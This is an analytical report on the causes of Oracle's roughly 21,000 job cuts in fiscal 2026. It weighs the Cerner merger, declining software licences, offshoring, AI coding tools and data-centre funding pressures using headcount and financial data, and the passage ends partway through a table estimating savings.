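The losses were spread fairly evenly across Oracle's functions. If Oracle had cut every function by 13%, about 18,000 of the 21,000 lost jobs would have come from the same functions. The main differences are that sales lost about 2,000 more jobs than it would have under a uniform cut, and services about 2,000 fewer. This pattern looks more like a search for savings almost everywhere than cuts made only where AI tools had taken over the work. But the categories are broad, so some research teams could have lost a third of their programmers while others grew.

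If AI replacing workers were the main cause, we would expect the deepest cuts in programming and customer support. But research and development shrank only slightly faster than the company as a whole, and cloud and software operations, which include support, shrank more slowly. General and administrative staff, who do a lot of routine paperwork, also seem to have been cut less than average.

A shift towards AI products more easily explains the heavy losses in sales. Oracle's growth comes increasingly from very large contracts to rent computing power to AI developers. Its contracted future revenue rose by $85 billion in the last quarter of fiscal 2026, according to The Next Web's *Oracle cut 21,000 jobs this year* (2026). Selling a few very large contracts probably takes far fewer salespeople per dollar than selling databases and payroll programs to thousands of companies. But AI may also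 have contributed by taking over some sales work, such as writing to and calling potential customers.

Severance costs suggest that layoffs, and not just resignations, produced this pattern. Millward reported that 37% of the restructuring plan's costs went to the cloud and software business, 16% to services and 4% to hardware, before Oracle raised the budget in September 2026. The remaining 43% presumably went to research and administration. If Oracle counts most salespeople in the cloud and software business, that business accounted for 43% of the fall in headcount, services for 14%, hardware for 5%, and research and administration for 38%. These shares are close to the cost shares, considering how much severance varies between countries.

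The cuts do not seem to have targeted long-serving employees, who are often the best paid. The health-technology news site Telecare Aware reported in *The Oracle shoe dropped* (2026) that many of the people dismissed in Kansas City had been there for 10 to 20 years. Across the company, however, the share of staff with at least ten years' service rose from 30% to 31%. Their number fell by about 10%, compared with 14% for everyone else, though some employees will have reached ten years during the period.

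### Cerner and the return to an earlier size

Oracle bought Cerner, now called Oracle Health, for $28.3 billion in June 2022. The merger left duplicate jobs because both companies had their own accountants, lawyers and marketing staff.

After the March 2026 layoffs, Constellation Research raised a possible argument that Oracle was "simply rightsizing after the Cerner acquisition". It compared Oracle's 162,000 employees in 2025 with 136,000 in 2019, choosing 2019 because technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic. Constellation's own summary, however, was that Oracle was choosing graphics processors over people.

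Oracle's earlier annual reports fit the Cerner part of the argument better than the pandemic part. The company grew from 136,000 employees in 2019 to only about 143,000 at the end of May 2022, about a week before the Cerner purchase closed. A year later it had 164,000. It now has 141,000, slightly fewer than before it bought Cerner.

Oracle had started cutting Cerner jobs much earlier, so the similar totals do not mean that the people who left came from Cerner. By mid-2023 it had reportedly dismissed almost 3,000 Cerner employees in marketing, engineering, accounting, legal and product teams (Healthcare Dive). HIT Consultant (2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Oracle's Kansas City workforce, most of which came from Cerner, had fallen by more than 5,000 to just over 6,000 by 2024. Oracle had therefore probably removed many of the duplicate jobs before fiscal 2026. Its total headcount still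 stayed near 160,000, which suggests that it was adding people elsewhere.

Oracle Health also had a reason to shrink that was unrelated to the merger. It had fewer hospitals using its software, so it needed fewer people to install and support it. Oracle Health has lost 57 acute-care customers since 2022, according to figures from the health-technology research firm KLAS, cited by HIT Consultant.

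The most detailed official evidence about these cuts is a layoff notice that Oracle (2026) sent to the state of Missouri on 31 March. It lists 539 jobs at the Kansas City campus by title, including 85 software developers, 92 people in product and programme management, 69 in sales, about 60 consultants and 36 IT systems analysts. Oracle also cut specialists in clinical terminology, who maintain the medical vocabulary in the software, and staff who handle health regulation.

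We would expect this mixture of jobs if Oracle was shrinking a product and needed fewer people to build, sell and install it. If AI coding tools had been the main reason for the cuts, we might expect programmers to make up more of the list. The tools could still explain some of the other losses, because smaller programming teams need fewer managers.

### How many of the cuts came from Oracle Health?

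The Next Web reported that an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 people lost their jobs at Oracle Health, formerly Cerner, and attributed the estimate to the investment bank TD Cowen. That would equal 38% to 48% of Oracle's net reduction of 21,000 jobs, enough to make Cerner central to any explanation of the cuts.

The origin of this estimate is doubtful. In January 2026, two months before the largest layoffs, TD Cowen published a widely reported research note. According to Capacity (2026), TD Cowen wrote that Oracle might cut up to 30,000 jobs company-wide, and that layoffs could free $8 billion to $10 billion in cash flow. *Oracle May Cut 30k Jobs and Sell Cerner* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the note also discussed Cerner as a business Oracle could sell. Reports of the note do not seem to include a separate estimate of job cuts at Oracle Health. TD Cowen may have made one later, or someone may have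 mistaken the $8 billion to $10 billion for 8,000 to 10,000 jobs.

The estimate of 8,000 job losses at Oracle Health also looks too high for the size of the business. Telecare Aware put Cerner's workforce at about 20,000 when Oracle made its first cuts there. Subtracting the 3,000 people reportedly dismissed by 2023 leaves 17,000. In March 2026, employees reported cuts of at least 30% in the unit that contains Oracle Health. If Oracle Health lost 30% of those 17,000 people, that would be about 5,000 jobs. It would have needed about 27,000 employees to lose 8,000 at that rate.

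Even the 30% is uncertain, because it comes from employees' posts and Indian press reports. People in badly hit teams have more reason to post about layoffs than others do. The 539 jobs in the Kansas City notice are about 9% of the workforce reported there in 2024, though the notice may leave out remote staff. Oracle Health probably lost thousands of people in fiscal 2026, but the evidence for 8,000 to 10,000 is poor.

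### The decline of licensed software

Oracle's shrinking software business gives it another reason to cut jobs. Verdict reported that software revenue fell by 1% to $24.5 billion in fiscal 2026, and by 2% in the final quarter, as customers moved to the cloud. Many of them still pay Oracle, which says in its latest 10-K that customers who moved from software support contracts to its cloud contributed $5.4 billion to the growth in annualised cloud revenue over three years.

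A customer's move to the cloud can remove jobs even when the customer stays with Oracle. A company that runs an Oracle program on its own computers may need consultants to install it, and Oracle's support staff have to deal with many old versions and unusual set-ups. In the cloud, Oracle can update the program for many customers at once. Oracle needs more people to run the data centres, but they may not be the same people or work in the same countries.

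The fall in licensed software revenue is still much too small to explain the cuts directly. If half of Oracle's 162,000 employees worked on licensed software and their number fell in line with its revenue, a 1% decline would remove about 800 jobs. Licensed software could explain many more cuts only if Oracle was cutting ahead of a decline it expected, or had found that it needed far fewer staff to serve cloud customers. Customers have also been moving to the cloud for more than a decade, which would normally reduce headcount gradually.

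Declining demand is an even weaker explanation for the cuts in services, where revenue rose by 10% over the year while headcount fell by 8%. This could be a sign of higher productivity.

### Cloud infrastructure and AI teams

If Oracle was shifting staff towards AI products, the teams that build and run its AI data centres should have grown, or at least lost fewer people. The Next Web reported that cloud infrastructure and AI teams were "largely spared, and some expanded". Oracle's headcount figures can't confirm this, because the cloud and software row combines people who run data centres with people who support old licences, and many of the engineers who design the cloud are presumably counted under research and development.

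There is good evidence that cloud infrastructure was not fully protected. Eurofound, the EU agency that keeps a record of large restructurings, lists the division among those affected by the cuts of late 2025. In March 2026 Bloomberg reported a hiring freeze in the cloud unit, according to a summary of Ford (2026), in *Oracle Plans Thousands of Job Cuts in Face of AI Cash Crunch*. Oracle also notified Washington state of 491 layoffs among remote workers and staff at its Seattle offices, as Reuters' *Oracle begins layoffs affecting thousands, CNBC reports* (2026) relayed. Much of its cloud infrastructure engineering is in Seattle, so some of those jobs were probably in that division. (They ended on 1 June, probably too late to affect the year-end headcount.)

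Millward found from a LinkedIn profile that Oracle's September round included someone whose job was to keep customers' graphics processors available in its data centres. A company that wanted only to move people from old products to AI would not obviously cut that job, though one case is weak evidence about the whole division.

Hale reported in September that Oracle was hiring for AI and data-centre roles. A change in how Oracle fills vacancies also suggests that it was looking for different skills. It filled 29% of its open positions above entry level with existing employees in fiscal 2025, but only 20% in fiscal 2026. The share fell in a year when thousands of Oracle's staff were losing their jobs and might have moved into vacant ones. Perhaps few of them had the skills for those jobs, or perhaps Oracle dismissed them too quickly to consider them. Oracle does not publish the number of vacancies,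 so we cannot calculate from these percentages how many people it hired.

The evidence therefore supports a partial shift. Oracle recruited for some AI work while cutting other jobs in the same division.

### Claims about offshoring and visas

Some employees may have lost their jobs to colleagues abroad. Oracle's American workforce fell by 16% and its foreign workforce by 12%, so the share of staff outside the United States rose from about 64% to 65%. If both had shrunk at the same rate, Oracle would have had about 1,500 more employees in the United States in May 2026.

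Those 1,500 jobs were not necessarily moved elsewhere. Oracle Health was formerly Cerner, which was based in Kansas City, so cuts to that business would fall more heavily on the United States. Oracle also cut jobs in countries where American companies often send work. Eurofound's record of the 2025 round lists cuts in India, the Philippines and Romania, and Telecare Aware relayed reports of cuts at NetSuite's development centre in India the following March.

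Offshoring is unlikely to explain most of the American job losses, because a large transfer of jobs abroad would normally have increased Oracle's foreign workforce, which fell by 12,000. It could still explain some layoffs, since Oracle could have moved some work abroad while cutting other foreign jobs, and the headcount doesn't include contractors.

Other reports suggested that Oracle was replacing Americans with foreign workers inside the United States. Business Today (2026) contrasted the layoffs with about 3,126 petitions that Oracle had filed for H-1B visas, which let employers bring in or keep skilled foreign workers. The American Bazaar reported that 2,690 of these were for fiscal 2025 and 436 for fiscal 2026 so far. Federal fiscal 2025 ended on 30 September 2025, so most of the petitions predate the March layoffs by at least six months.

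Most of the petitions were probably not for new employees either. Employers also file them to extend a current employee's visa or report a change of workplace, and the same person can need more than one in a year. The National Foundation for American Policy's *H-1B Petitions and Denial Rates in FY 2025* (2025) separates approvals for initial employment from the rest. Oracle had 482 initial approvals in fiscal 2025, up from 379 the year before. The foundation favours more skilled immigration, but it takes these counts from government data.

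The 482 approvals leave out people who already had an H-1B visa and moved to Oracle from another employer. Nationally, such transfers made up 37% of H-1B workers starting with a new employer. If Oracle's share was the same, it hired about 765 visa holders in total. Even if each had replaced an American, they would account for less than a tenth of the 9,000 jobs lost in the United States.

The law generally requires employers to pay H-1B workers the prevailing wage, but only certain companies, such as those with a high proportion of H-1B staff, must first try to recruit Americans. Business Today also wrote that companies must show they cannot find suitable domestic candidates before they use these visas, which is wrong for most employers. The visa rules alone would not have prevented Oracle from replacing staff with H-1B workers, but the small number of new visa holders gives reason to doubt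 that it did so on a large scale.

### Why 2026?

If the cuts were ordinary restructuring, their timing needs explaining. By the start of fiscal 2026, Oracle had owned Cerner for three years and had been losing licence customers to the cloud for much longer. Yet its headcount rose from about 159,000 to 162,000 in fiscal 2025. In fiscal 2026, headcount fell by 21,000 and restructuring expense rose almost fivefold. If fiscal 2025 was a normal year for restructuring expense, ordinary restructuring would account for only about a fifth of the fiscal 2026 expense.

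Oracle's change of leadership is one possible explanation. Clay Magouyrk and Mike Sicilia replaced Safra Catz as chief executive in September 2025, and Mark Hura took charge of sales the same month. New executives often reorganise what they inherit, and sales later lost a larger share of its staff than any other big function. But Oracle had opened the restructuring plan by the end of August, before these appointments. Magouyrk had also run cloud infrastructure, so his promotion may itself have been part of Oracle's turn towards AI.

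Oracle may also have given up on parts of the hospital business after losing customers for several years, though the timing would have been odd. The US Department of Veterans Affairs was about to resume installing Oracle's record system, with 13 facilities planned for 2026, and Telecare Aware questioned whether Oracle would have enough staff for the work. Oracle may still have had people to spare on its other hospital products.

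Ordinary causes seem to explain which jobs were vulnerable better than why so many were cut at once. A consultant who installed software for a shrinking number of hospitals might well have lost her job by 2028 in any case. But the cost of data centres, or AI tools that let her colleagues cover her work, could have brought the layoff forward to 2026.

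## The case that AI took over the work

AI replaced Oracle's employees only if the company had tools that could do their work, used them for it, and cut jobs as a result. Oracle's executives have claimed all three for software developers, but they have said much less about the salespeople, consultants and support staff who held most of the lost jobs.

### The statement of 10 March 2026

Oracle most directly credited AI with reducing its need for staff in its results release for the quarter to 28 February, three weeks before the main layoffs. Oracle (2026) wrote that AI models had become so efficient at generating code that it had been restructuring its product development teams into smaller groups. It said the technology was enabling it to "build more software in less time with fewer people", which made its cloud applications cheaper to build and more profitable.

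Oracle says it made the teams smaller because the AI tools were efficient, which is a claim that AI replaced workers. It also says the reorganisation had already begun, so it was not only predicting what AI would do.

The claim covers only product development. Research and development lost about 7,000 of the 21,000 jobs, so even if coding tools explained all of those losses, they would account for only a third of the total. The release also doesn't mention layoffs. "Fewer people" could mean fewer people per product, since a company can split a team of 12 into three teams of four and build three products without dismissing anyone. But the number of research and development staff fell by about 14% over the year, so Oracle cannot have just reassigned them all.

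### What executives said on and after the March call

On the earnings call that day, co-chief executive Mike Sicilia told investors that coding tools were letting smaller engineering teams deliver more complete products faster, Gizmodo reported. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman and co-founder, said the tools allowed the company to build software to automate an entire industry, such as health care, according to Quartz.

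In its results release of 10 June, Oracle (2026) attributed the growth in its adjusted operating profit to higher revenue and "operating efficiency actions taken during the quarter", when the main layoffs happened. It didn't connect those actions to AI, although its 10-K later that month linked AI to some of the job cuts. Oracle told the BBC, according to TechRepublic's *Oracle Cuts 21,000 Jobs as It Rebuilds Around AI*, that it would keep restructuring its development group so that it had the right people for its cloud and AI products. That sounds more like a shift of staff towards AI products than AI doing their work.

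On the September call, Sicilia described AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, doing office tasks while employees oversee them and handle exceptions. The quotations in Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* show that he was talking about Oracle's customers. He also said that Oracle would unveil agents in October 2026 to automate much of the work of installing its applications. Oracle's consultants do that work today. The new agents are unlikely to have replaced the 3,000 services employees who had gone by the end of May, unless Oracle had been using an earlier version internally. The timing fits better with cuts made in anticipation of AI.

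The chief financial officer, Hilary Maxson, gave staff another account of efficiency on 15 September, the day after the latest layoffs began. She said she really disliked the phrase "doing more with less", and spoke of simplifying processes that don't help customers and choosing where to use resources (Scott, 2026, *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) CFO Pushes Back*). Neither she nor the other executives discussed the layoffs directly. But if Oracle stops doing some of its work, it can cut jobs without AI taking over that work.

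### The tools inside Oracle

Oracle was using AI to write code months before the March layoffs. On 14 October 2025, Ellison told a company conference that "a lot of the code that Oracle is writing, Oracle isn't writing". He said AI models were writing it after employees described what they wanted the program to do. He also rejected the idea that AI will replace all human beings, according to the transcript in *Oracle at AI World 2025* (2025).

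After the layoffs, the remark circulated in a stronger form. IBTimes UK left out the words "a lot of" and placed it in a recent earnings discussion, which made it sound like an explanation for the job cuts. The original remark is weaker evidence, because "a lot" could mean a fifth of the code or most of it, and Ellison was speaking at an event where Oracle promotes its products. But if developers were already using the tools in October, Oracle had at least five months to see what they could do before it sent the March emails.

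Oracle has also used AI in sales. It used its own customer data to predict what customers would buy, choose which existing customers to cite as references, and write personalised sales emails, according to TechFinitive's *Oracle's Larry Ellison outlines AI future built on secure access*. These tasks are part of a salesperson's job, and sales lost about 19% of its staff. But salespeople also negotiate prices and meet customers, and Oracle has not said how much time the tools save.

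The Stack quoted a statement about a thousand AI agents as a possible example of internal automation, but these seem to be agents in the applications that Oracle sells. By September, Sicilia counted more than 2,300 agents that customers had put to use. Such agents may replace work at Oracle's customers without affecting any jobs at Oracle.

Oracle has not published the figures that would settle the matter, such as how many employees use the tools, how much of the code AI writes, or how large a typical team was before and after the cuts. Its September 10-Q, quoted in SmarterArticles' *Oracle Layoffs Barely Fund AI* (2026), repeats the June wording about adopting AI in "certain functions" and still doesn't name them.

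### What AI agents could do by early 2026

The nonprofit METR measures AI models by the length of the programming tasks they can complete half the time, based on how long those tasks take skilled people. In August 2025, when Oracle's first layoffs began, the best public model reached a little over two hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, reached nearly five hours. By February 2026, METR's estimate for the best model was above ten hours, with a wide margin of error.

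Opus 4.5 succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about half an hour. By the March layoffs, agents could do a large part of a programmer's work, but they failed often enough that someone had to check it.

Checking AI's work takes time, so a capable tool doesn't always make a team faster. In an experiment METR published in 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had sped them up. METR wrote in February 2026 that newer tools probably did make developers faster, but it could not say by how much, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI.

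Larger experiments showed gains even with older tools. Zheyuan Cui and colleagues studied 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company and found that those with an AI coding assistant completed about 26% more tasks. In customer support, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 agents and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve about 15% more issues per hour.

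Oracle would have needed gains of roughly this size to keep output the same. With 14% fewer research staff, each remaining person would have to do 16% more. Cloud and software operations, which include customer support, lost 10% of their staff, so each remaining person there would have to do 11% more.

Developers also spend much of their time on work other than coding, such as meetings, design and customers' problems. If coding takes 40% of their week, AI tools must cut coding time by 35% to free 14% of the whole week. That was ambitious for a company of Oracle's size, but possible with the tools of early 2026. It is less plausible for the first round of layoffs, in August and September 2025, when the best agents could handle only much shorter tasks.

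Research and cloud operations together lost about 10,000 jobs, a little under half the total. So AI could have replaced workers on a large scale, though that doesn't mean it did, and the cloud figure includes data-centre staff whose work is less like answering customers' questions. Consultants and salespeople lost about 9,000 jobs between them, but there is less research suggesting that AI could have done enough of their work to replace them.

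### What former employees say

Time magazine interviewed eight former employees after the March layoffs. Several had used Oracle's AI tools at work, and they disagreed about how well the tools worked.

A senior manager of software development said junior engineers, told to use AI, produced a lot of faulty code, which senior engineers then had to understand and fix. A technical writer said Oracle's internal chatbots saved her team no time. But a former Cerner employee said AI was helpful and was the only way she could get through her workload.

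The writer and the Cerner employee also said that Oracle had asked them to document their work or help train AI systems on it. This is some of the best evidence that managers wanted AI to take over particular jobs, but it doesn't establish that AI had learned to do them. If Oracle dismissed the writer while its chatbots still could not write usable manuals, the cut was anticipatory.

The Cerner employee's account suggests that longer hours could also have kept output up. She said that after the September 2025 layoffs, Oracle raised its expectations and she worked 60 to 80 hours a week. If a team of five loses one member and the others go from 40 hours a week to 50, the team works as many hours as before. Outsiders would see the same output from fewer people and might attribute that entirely to AI.

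These interviews are limited evidence. Eight people cannot represent a workforce of 162,000, and people who have just lost their jobs may judge the tools that were supposed to replace them more harshly than colleagues who stayed would. But the eight had used the tools in their daily work, and Oracle declined to comment on the article.

Some of the people dismissed had senior technical jobs. Computer Weekly found posts by a software development architect and a founding engineer of Oracle's cloud file-storage service. Experienced people still had to check the code that AI tools wrote, so these cuts are harder to attribute to AI than cuts among junior programmers. Cost-cutting could easily explain them, because senior engineers are expensive. But a handful of posts isn't enough to establish how common such cuts were.

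### The 47 database administrators

The most specific account of AI replacing Oracle workers concerns a unit in Austin, Texas. AI agents reportedly took over the work of 47 database administrators, leaving three senior architects to supervise. The Next Web attributed the account to Time and said it could not verify the account from Oracle's disclosures. It also wrote that Oracle "has described" replacing whole teams of this kind, but cited no statement from Oracle.

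On 12 March 2026, before the main layoffs, the financial news site investingLive (2026) cited unnamed people inside Oracle who said the company had spent about eight months testing AI agents that maintained databases, tuned their performance and checked their backups. The agents reportedly detected and dealt with 94% of problems before a person had to step in. Time's article about the former employees doesn't include this account.

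Other details in the same report have not held up well:

| investingLive's report of 12 March | What other evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Oracle had publicly confirmed 20,000 to 30,000 job cuts | Oracle had confirmed no number |
| Cuts could reach 45,000 | Headcount fell by 21,000 over the whole fiscal year |
| Some staff would receive up to 18 months' salary | Reported US severance had a limit of 26 weeks' salary |
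| Unvested shares would vest early | Staff reportedly lost their unvested shares |

The severance terms come from Business Insider, as relayed by SmarterArticles. Some senior employees may have negotiated better terms, and Oracle could have changed its plans after 12 March. But the sources were wrong about too much for us to rely on what they say about the administrators.

The story is technically believable. Since 2018 Oracle has sold a database that can install its own updates, tune itself and make backups, so many of these tasks needed no person even before the current AI agents existed, which makes it less clear that new AI was responsible. The numbers also fit suspiciously well. If agents handle 94% of the problems, 6% remain, and 6% of 47 people is about three. But the problems that agents can't solve are probably the hardest and most time-consuming, so a real team would likely need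 more than three people.

The story is therefore unconfirmed. Even if it is true, it accounts for 44 jobs, about 0.2% of the fall in Oracle's headcount.

### Why the annual figures prove little

If AI took over the work, Oracle should have produced as much as before with fewer people. Its annual figures for research and services seem relevant. Research spending rose by 4% in fiscal 2026 while research staff fell by 14%. In services, revenue rose by 10% and the profit margin rose from 19% to 27%, although Oracle ended the year with 3,000 fewer services employees.

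Revenue and spending cover the whole year, but headcount is measured on its last day. Oracle sent the largest round of dismissals on 31 March, two months before the year ended. If a team of 50 loses seven people at the end of March, it is 14% smaller on 31 May, but its average size over the year has fallen by only 2%. Oracle employed and paid most of its research staff for most of the year. Even if the dates matched, research spending would not measure how much software Oracle produced.

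The services margin has a similar problem. A 27% margin on revenue of $5.74 billion implies costs of about $4.2 billion, roughly the same as the year before, when revenue was about $500 million lower. So the margin improved mainly because revenue grew. Consultants who worked at Oracle until the spring earned much of that revenue.

### Results since June 2026

The quarter from June to August 2026 is a better test because it began two months after the main layoffs and ended before the September round. Most of the same quarter of 2025 came before any of the cuts. Oracle (2026) published the figures for both quarters.

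| | June–August 2025 | June–August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services revenue | $1,349 million | $1,414 million | +5% |
| Services expense | $1,099 million | $1,052 million | −4% |
| Research and development expense | $2,491 million | $2,401 million | −4% |
| The same, without share-based pay | $1,844 million | $1,734 million | −6% |

Oracle's services business provides the best evidence of higher productivity. It started the 2026 quarter with 8% fewer staff and still earned 5% more revenue, or about 14% more per employee. AI may have helped consultants work faster. Oracle could also have raised its prices, dropped its least profitable projects, or relied on longer hours like those the Cerner employee described.

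The cuts may have limited what the division could do. Its year-on-year revenue growth slowed from 13% in the quarter to May to 5% in the next quarter. Revenue fell by 7% between those two quarters, whereas it had barely changed between the same quarters in 2025. Customers may have ordered less work, but losing too many consultants would have had the same effect on revenue.

Contractors could have taken over some of the work. Oracle's services expense includes payments to outside contractors, so it would hardly have fallen if Oracle had replaced most of the departed staff with contractors at similar rates. It fell by 4%, half as much as headcount. Pay rises or the departure of mainly lower-paid staff could explain the difference, but so could replacing some of the staff with contractors.

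Research expense also fell by much less than the number of research staff, even excluding share-based pay. We would expect this if Oracle had replaced some programmers with AI tools, because it would have to pay for the tools and the computers that run them. But the accounts don't separate those costs, and a large share of those who left may have been lower-paid programmers.

It is too early to tell whether the cuts have hurt Oracle's software. Cloud application revenue grew 10% in the latest quarter, the same rate as in the quarter before, but customers subscribe for long periods to programs that Oracle wrote years ago. If Oracle now has too few developers, late products and unfixed faults are likely to appear before revenue falls.

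Oracle has released new products since the layoffs, including an AI version of NetSuite, and in September it announced a new hospital records system made up of AI agents. So the smaller teams can still finish large projects. However, some of this work began when Oracle had many more developers, since it was already rebuilding Cerner's code with AI in October 2025.

TechRepublic identified support, product plans and installation times as the main concerns for customers after the cuts. Oracle doesn't regularly publish figures for any of them, so a decline in quality is hard to detect from outside.

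The AI and data-centre jobs that Hale reported Oracle recruiting for in September are mostly different from the ones it cut, so the recruitment doesn't suggest that Oracle tried to replace workers with AI and failed. Oracle also cut more engineering jobs that month, which suggests that its managers did not think they had dismissed too many engineers in March. However, they might have wanted the savings badly enough to accept the damage from losing too many.

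### Oracle's interest in saying that AI works

Oracle rents computers to AI developers and sells AI agents to businesses, so it gains if people believe AI can do office work. Claiming that AI lets its own programmers work with fewer colleagues helps advertise those products.

Oracle had another motive in March. Investors had been selling shares in software companies because they feared that customers would use AI to write their own programs. Fortune (2026) reported that Oracle's shares had fallen by roughly 20% since the start of the year. Executives spent part of the March call arguing that the company was safe, and Ellison said that coding tools made Oracle "a disruptor". The statement about smaller teams was part of that argument. Oracle needed investors to believe that AI made its own developers much faster, but not that a bank could use AI to build a replacement for Oracle's accounting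 software.

Oracle sells AI, which is a good reason to distrust the size of the gains it implies, but a weaker reason to think there were none. Many companies that don't sell AI also report that it helps their programmers, and the experiments on developers found gains independently of Oracle. Oracle also told investors about a reorganisation it said it had already made. Inventing one would have been risky, because thousands of employees would have known the statement was false.

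If Oracle mainly wanted to advertise its AI, we would also expect it to have mentioned AI whenever it explained the layoffs. But it left AI out of the dismissal emails and did not tell the BBC that AI had replaced anyone. Oracle may still have been advertising, since a company might well boast to investors and be more tactful with the people it dismisses. However, advertising cannot explain why the number of research staff then fell by thousands. Either the tools had made some of those people unnecessary, or Oracle had another reason to do without them.

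## The case that the cuts helped pay for data centres

The most obvious explanation besides AI is that Oracle needed money for its data centres, which cost far more in fiscal 2026 than its business brought in. Several analysts argued that the company was dismissing people to help close the gap. We can use Oracle's accounts to measure the gap and estimate what the cuts saved, but the argument about managers' motives depends on press reports and timing.

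### The cash shortfall

The figures below come from the cash flow and income statements in Oracle's 10-K.

| Fiscal year | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Interest expense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $18.7 billion | $6.9 billion | $11.8 billion | $3.5 billion |
| 2025 | $20.8 billion | $21.2 billion | −$0.4 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 2026 | $32.0 billion | $55.7 billion | −$23.7 billion | $4.6 billion |

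Oracle's operations brought in 54% more cash in fiscal 2026 than in the year before, but capital expenditure rose by 162%, so free cash flow fell by more than $23 billion.

Oracle also had to pay $5.8 billion of dividends and repay old debts. It covered all this mostly by borrowing. It issued $43 billion of senior notes, which are ordinary corporate bonds, and raised another $5 billion from preferred stock that will later convert into common shares. It also received $4.3 billion for its stake in the chip designer Ampere. Its total borrowings rose from about $93 billion to $130 billion.

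The new notes carry interest rates of up to 6.85%, and the last are due in 2066. Multiplying each issue by its rate gives about $2.4 billion of interest a year. Oracle paid only part of that in fiscal 2026 because it issued more than half of the notes in February. Its interest bill will therefore keep rising even if it borrows nothing more.

The timing of the cuts fits the funding explanation reasonably well. Oracle's capital expenditure tripled in fiscal 2025, but cash from operations still covered nearly all of it, and the company added about 3,000 employees. In fiscal 2026, cash from operations covered only 57% of capital expenditure, and headcount fell by 21,000.

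### The OpenAI contract

Oracle is building so quickly because it has already sold much of the computing power. Its remaining performance obligations, the contracted revenue it has not yet earned, rose from $138 billion in May 2025 to $638 billion a year later.

OpenAI accounts for roughly half of that, according to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power over about five years (cited in Cyprus Mail, 2025). TD Cowen estimated that Oracle might have to spend $156 billion on equipment and buildings to supply it, Capacity reported. That is nearly three times Oracle's capital expenditure in fiscal 2026.

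Oracle has to pay for processors and power long before customers pay for most of the computing they will use. It expected to earn only 12% of the $638 billion in revenue, or about $77 billion, in the following twelve months, and more than half after three years.

Oracle also depends heavily on OpenAI being able to pay. If OpenAI failed, Oracle might be unable to fill some of its data centres. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use spare capacity for their own services, but Oracle has much less need for computing capacity of its own. In its 10-K, Oracle warns that some customers may have large debts and that it could be left with commitments for excess space.

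### Pressure from shareholders and lenders

Lenders were already worried about Oracle when the first round of layoffs began in August 2025. The credit-rating agency Moody's had changed its outlook on the company from stable to negative a month earlier, and in September it warned about Oracle's reliance on large commitments from a few customers.

Shareholders became more worried over the winter. By early February 2026, Oracle's shares had fallen about 50% from their September peak, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). On Sunday 1 February the company said it would raise up to $50 billion during the year by selling bonds and shares. The next day it posted on X that it was "highly confident" OpenAI could raise money and meet its commitments. The post seems to have worried investors instead of reassuring them, and the shares closed 2.8% lower.

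Fortune (2026) noted that the price of insuring Oracle's debt against default fell by 17% at the same time. Lenders were therefore less worried, while shareholders were more worried. One likely reason is that selling new shares protects lenders, since Oracle never has to repay that money, but leaves each existing shareholder with a smaller part of the company. Saving money on staff helps both groups, so it appeals to managers who need to satisfy both.

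The pressure increased after the March layoffs. In June, Oracle forecast capital expenditure of up to $95 billion for fiscal 2027, and its shares fell 8.9% in after-hours trading, Outlook Business reported. Oracle expected customers to pay for up to $25 billion of this, so it would have to cover about $70 billion itself.

S&P Global Ratings, another agency that grades companies' debt, lowered Oracle's rating that summer from BBB to BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating. The next rating down is junk, which many pension funds and insurers avoid or may hold only in small amounts. S&P raised its forecast of Oracle's fiscal 2027 shortfall from $24 billion to nearly $42 billion, according to PPC Land. The Next Web's *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* reported that Oracle's ten-year bonds were yielding about 6.5%.

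The downgrade came after the March layoffs, so it cannot have caused them, but it could have influenced the September round. Managers also had reason to fear a downgrade long before it happened.

### Where the funding argument came from

TD Cowen made the best-known version of the argument in its January 2026 research note, which Asianet Newsable dates to the week before Oracle announced its $50 billion plan. The note came out about two months before the main layoffs, so the savings in it were a forecast.

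The bank estimated that cutting 20,000 to 30,000 jobs would free $8 billion to $10 billion in cash flow. The estimate was still unconfirmed on 12 March. Oracle executives had neither confirmed nor denied layoffs on that week's earnings call, according to BenefitsPRO (2026).

BenefitsPRO also wrote that the "stated purpose, per the note" was to fund the data centres. This was TD Cowen's account of why Oracle might cut jobs, not a statement by Oracle.

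TD Cowen had forecast that Oracle would cut between 20,000 and 30,000 jobs. After the dismissal emails went out, Constellation Research gave the same range as the number Oracle "has cut". It also wrote that Oracle was choosing graphics processors over people, based on the company's debts and negative cash flow. These are good evidence that Oracle had a motive to make that choice, but not that it did. By September, Stanciuc was stating as fact that the cuts helped pay for data centres.

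Agreement among these writers is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them drew the same conclusion from the same accounts, and some were probably repeating the same note.

Bloomberg's report in early March is more useful because it described what Oracle was planning. According to its abstract (Ford, 2026), Oracle meant the cuts to help it manage its cash during the data-centre expansion, and they would affect several divisions. The report was right about the divisions, since every function shrank over the year. Ford also saw the plan as part of a wider trend of technology companies cutting staff to offset AI spending, which Meta also did in 2026.

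But Ford also wrote that some of the cuts would target roles that Oracle expected to need less because of AI, which would make those cuts anticipatory. So funding isn't the only explanation given in the best report that supports it.

TD Cowen's forecast is some evidence that Oracle cut jobs because it needed cash. The bank predicted large layoffs on that basis, and the fall in headcount of 21,000 was within its range. But that fall includes resignations and more than 3,000 layoffs made before the note. TD Cowen may also have heard that cuts were coming, and someone who believed that AI coding tools were about to shrink Oracle's workforce could have made the same forecast.

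### An estimate of the savings

We can check TD Cowen's figure against Oracle's accounts using the new estimate below, which neither Oracle nor the bank has published. For each function, we divide the fiscal 2026 expense by the average number of employees, then multiply the result by the number of jobs lost. The average is the midpoint between the May 2025 headcount, from Oracle's *Fiscal Year 2025 Form 10-K Annual Report* (2025), and the May 2026 headcount.

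| Function | Expense | Average employees | Expense per employee | Jobs lost | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $10.27 billion | 46,500 | $221,000 | 7,000 | $1.55 billion |
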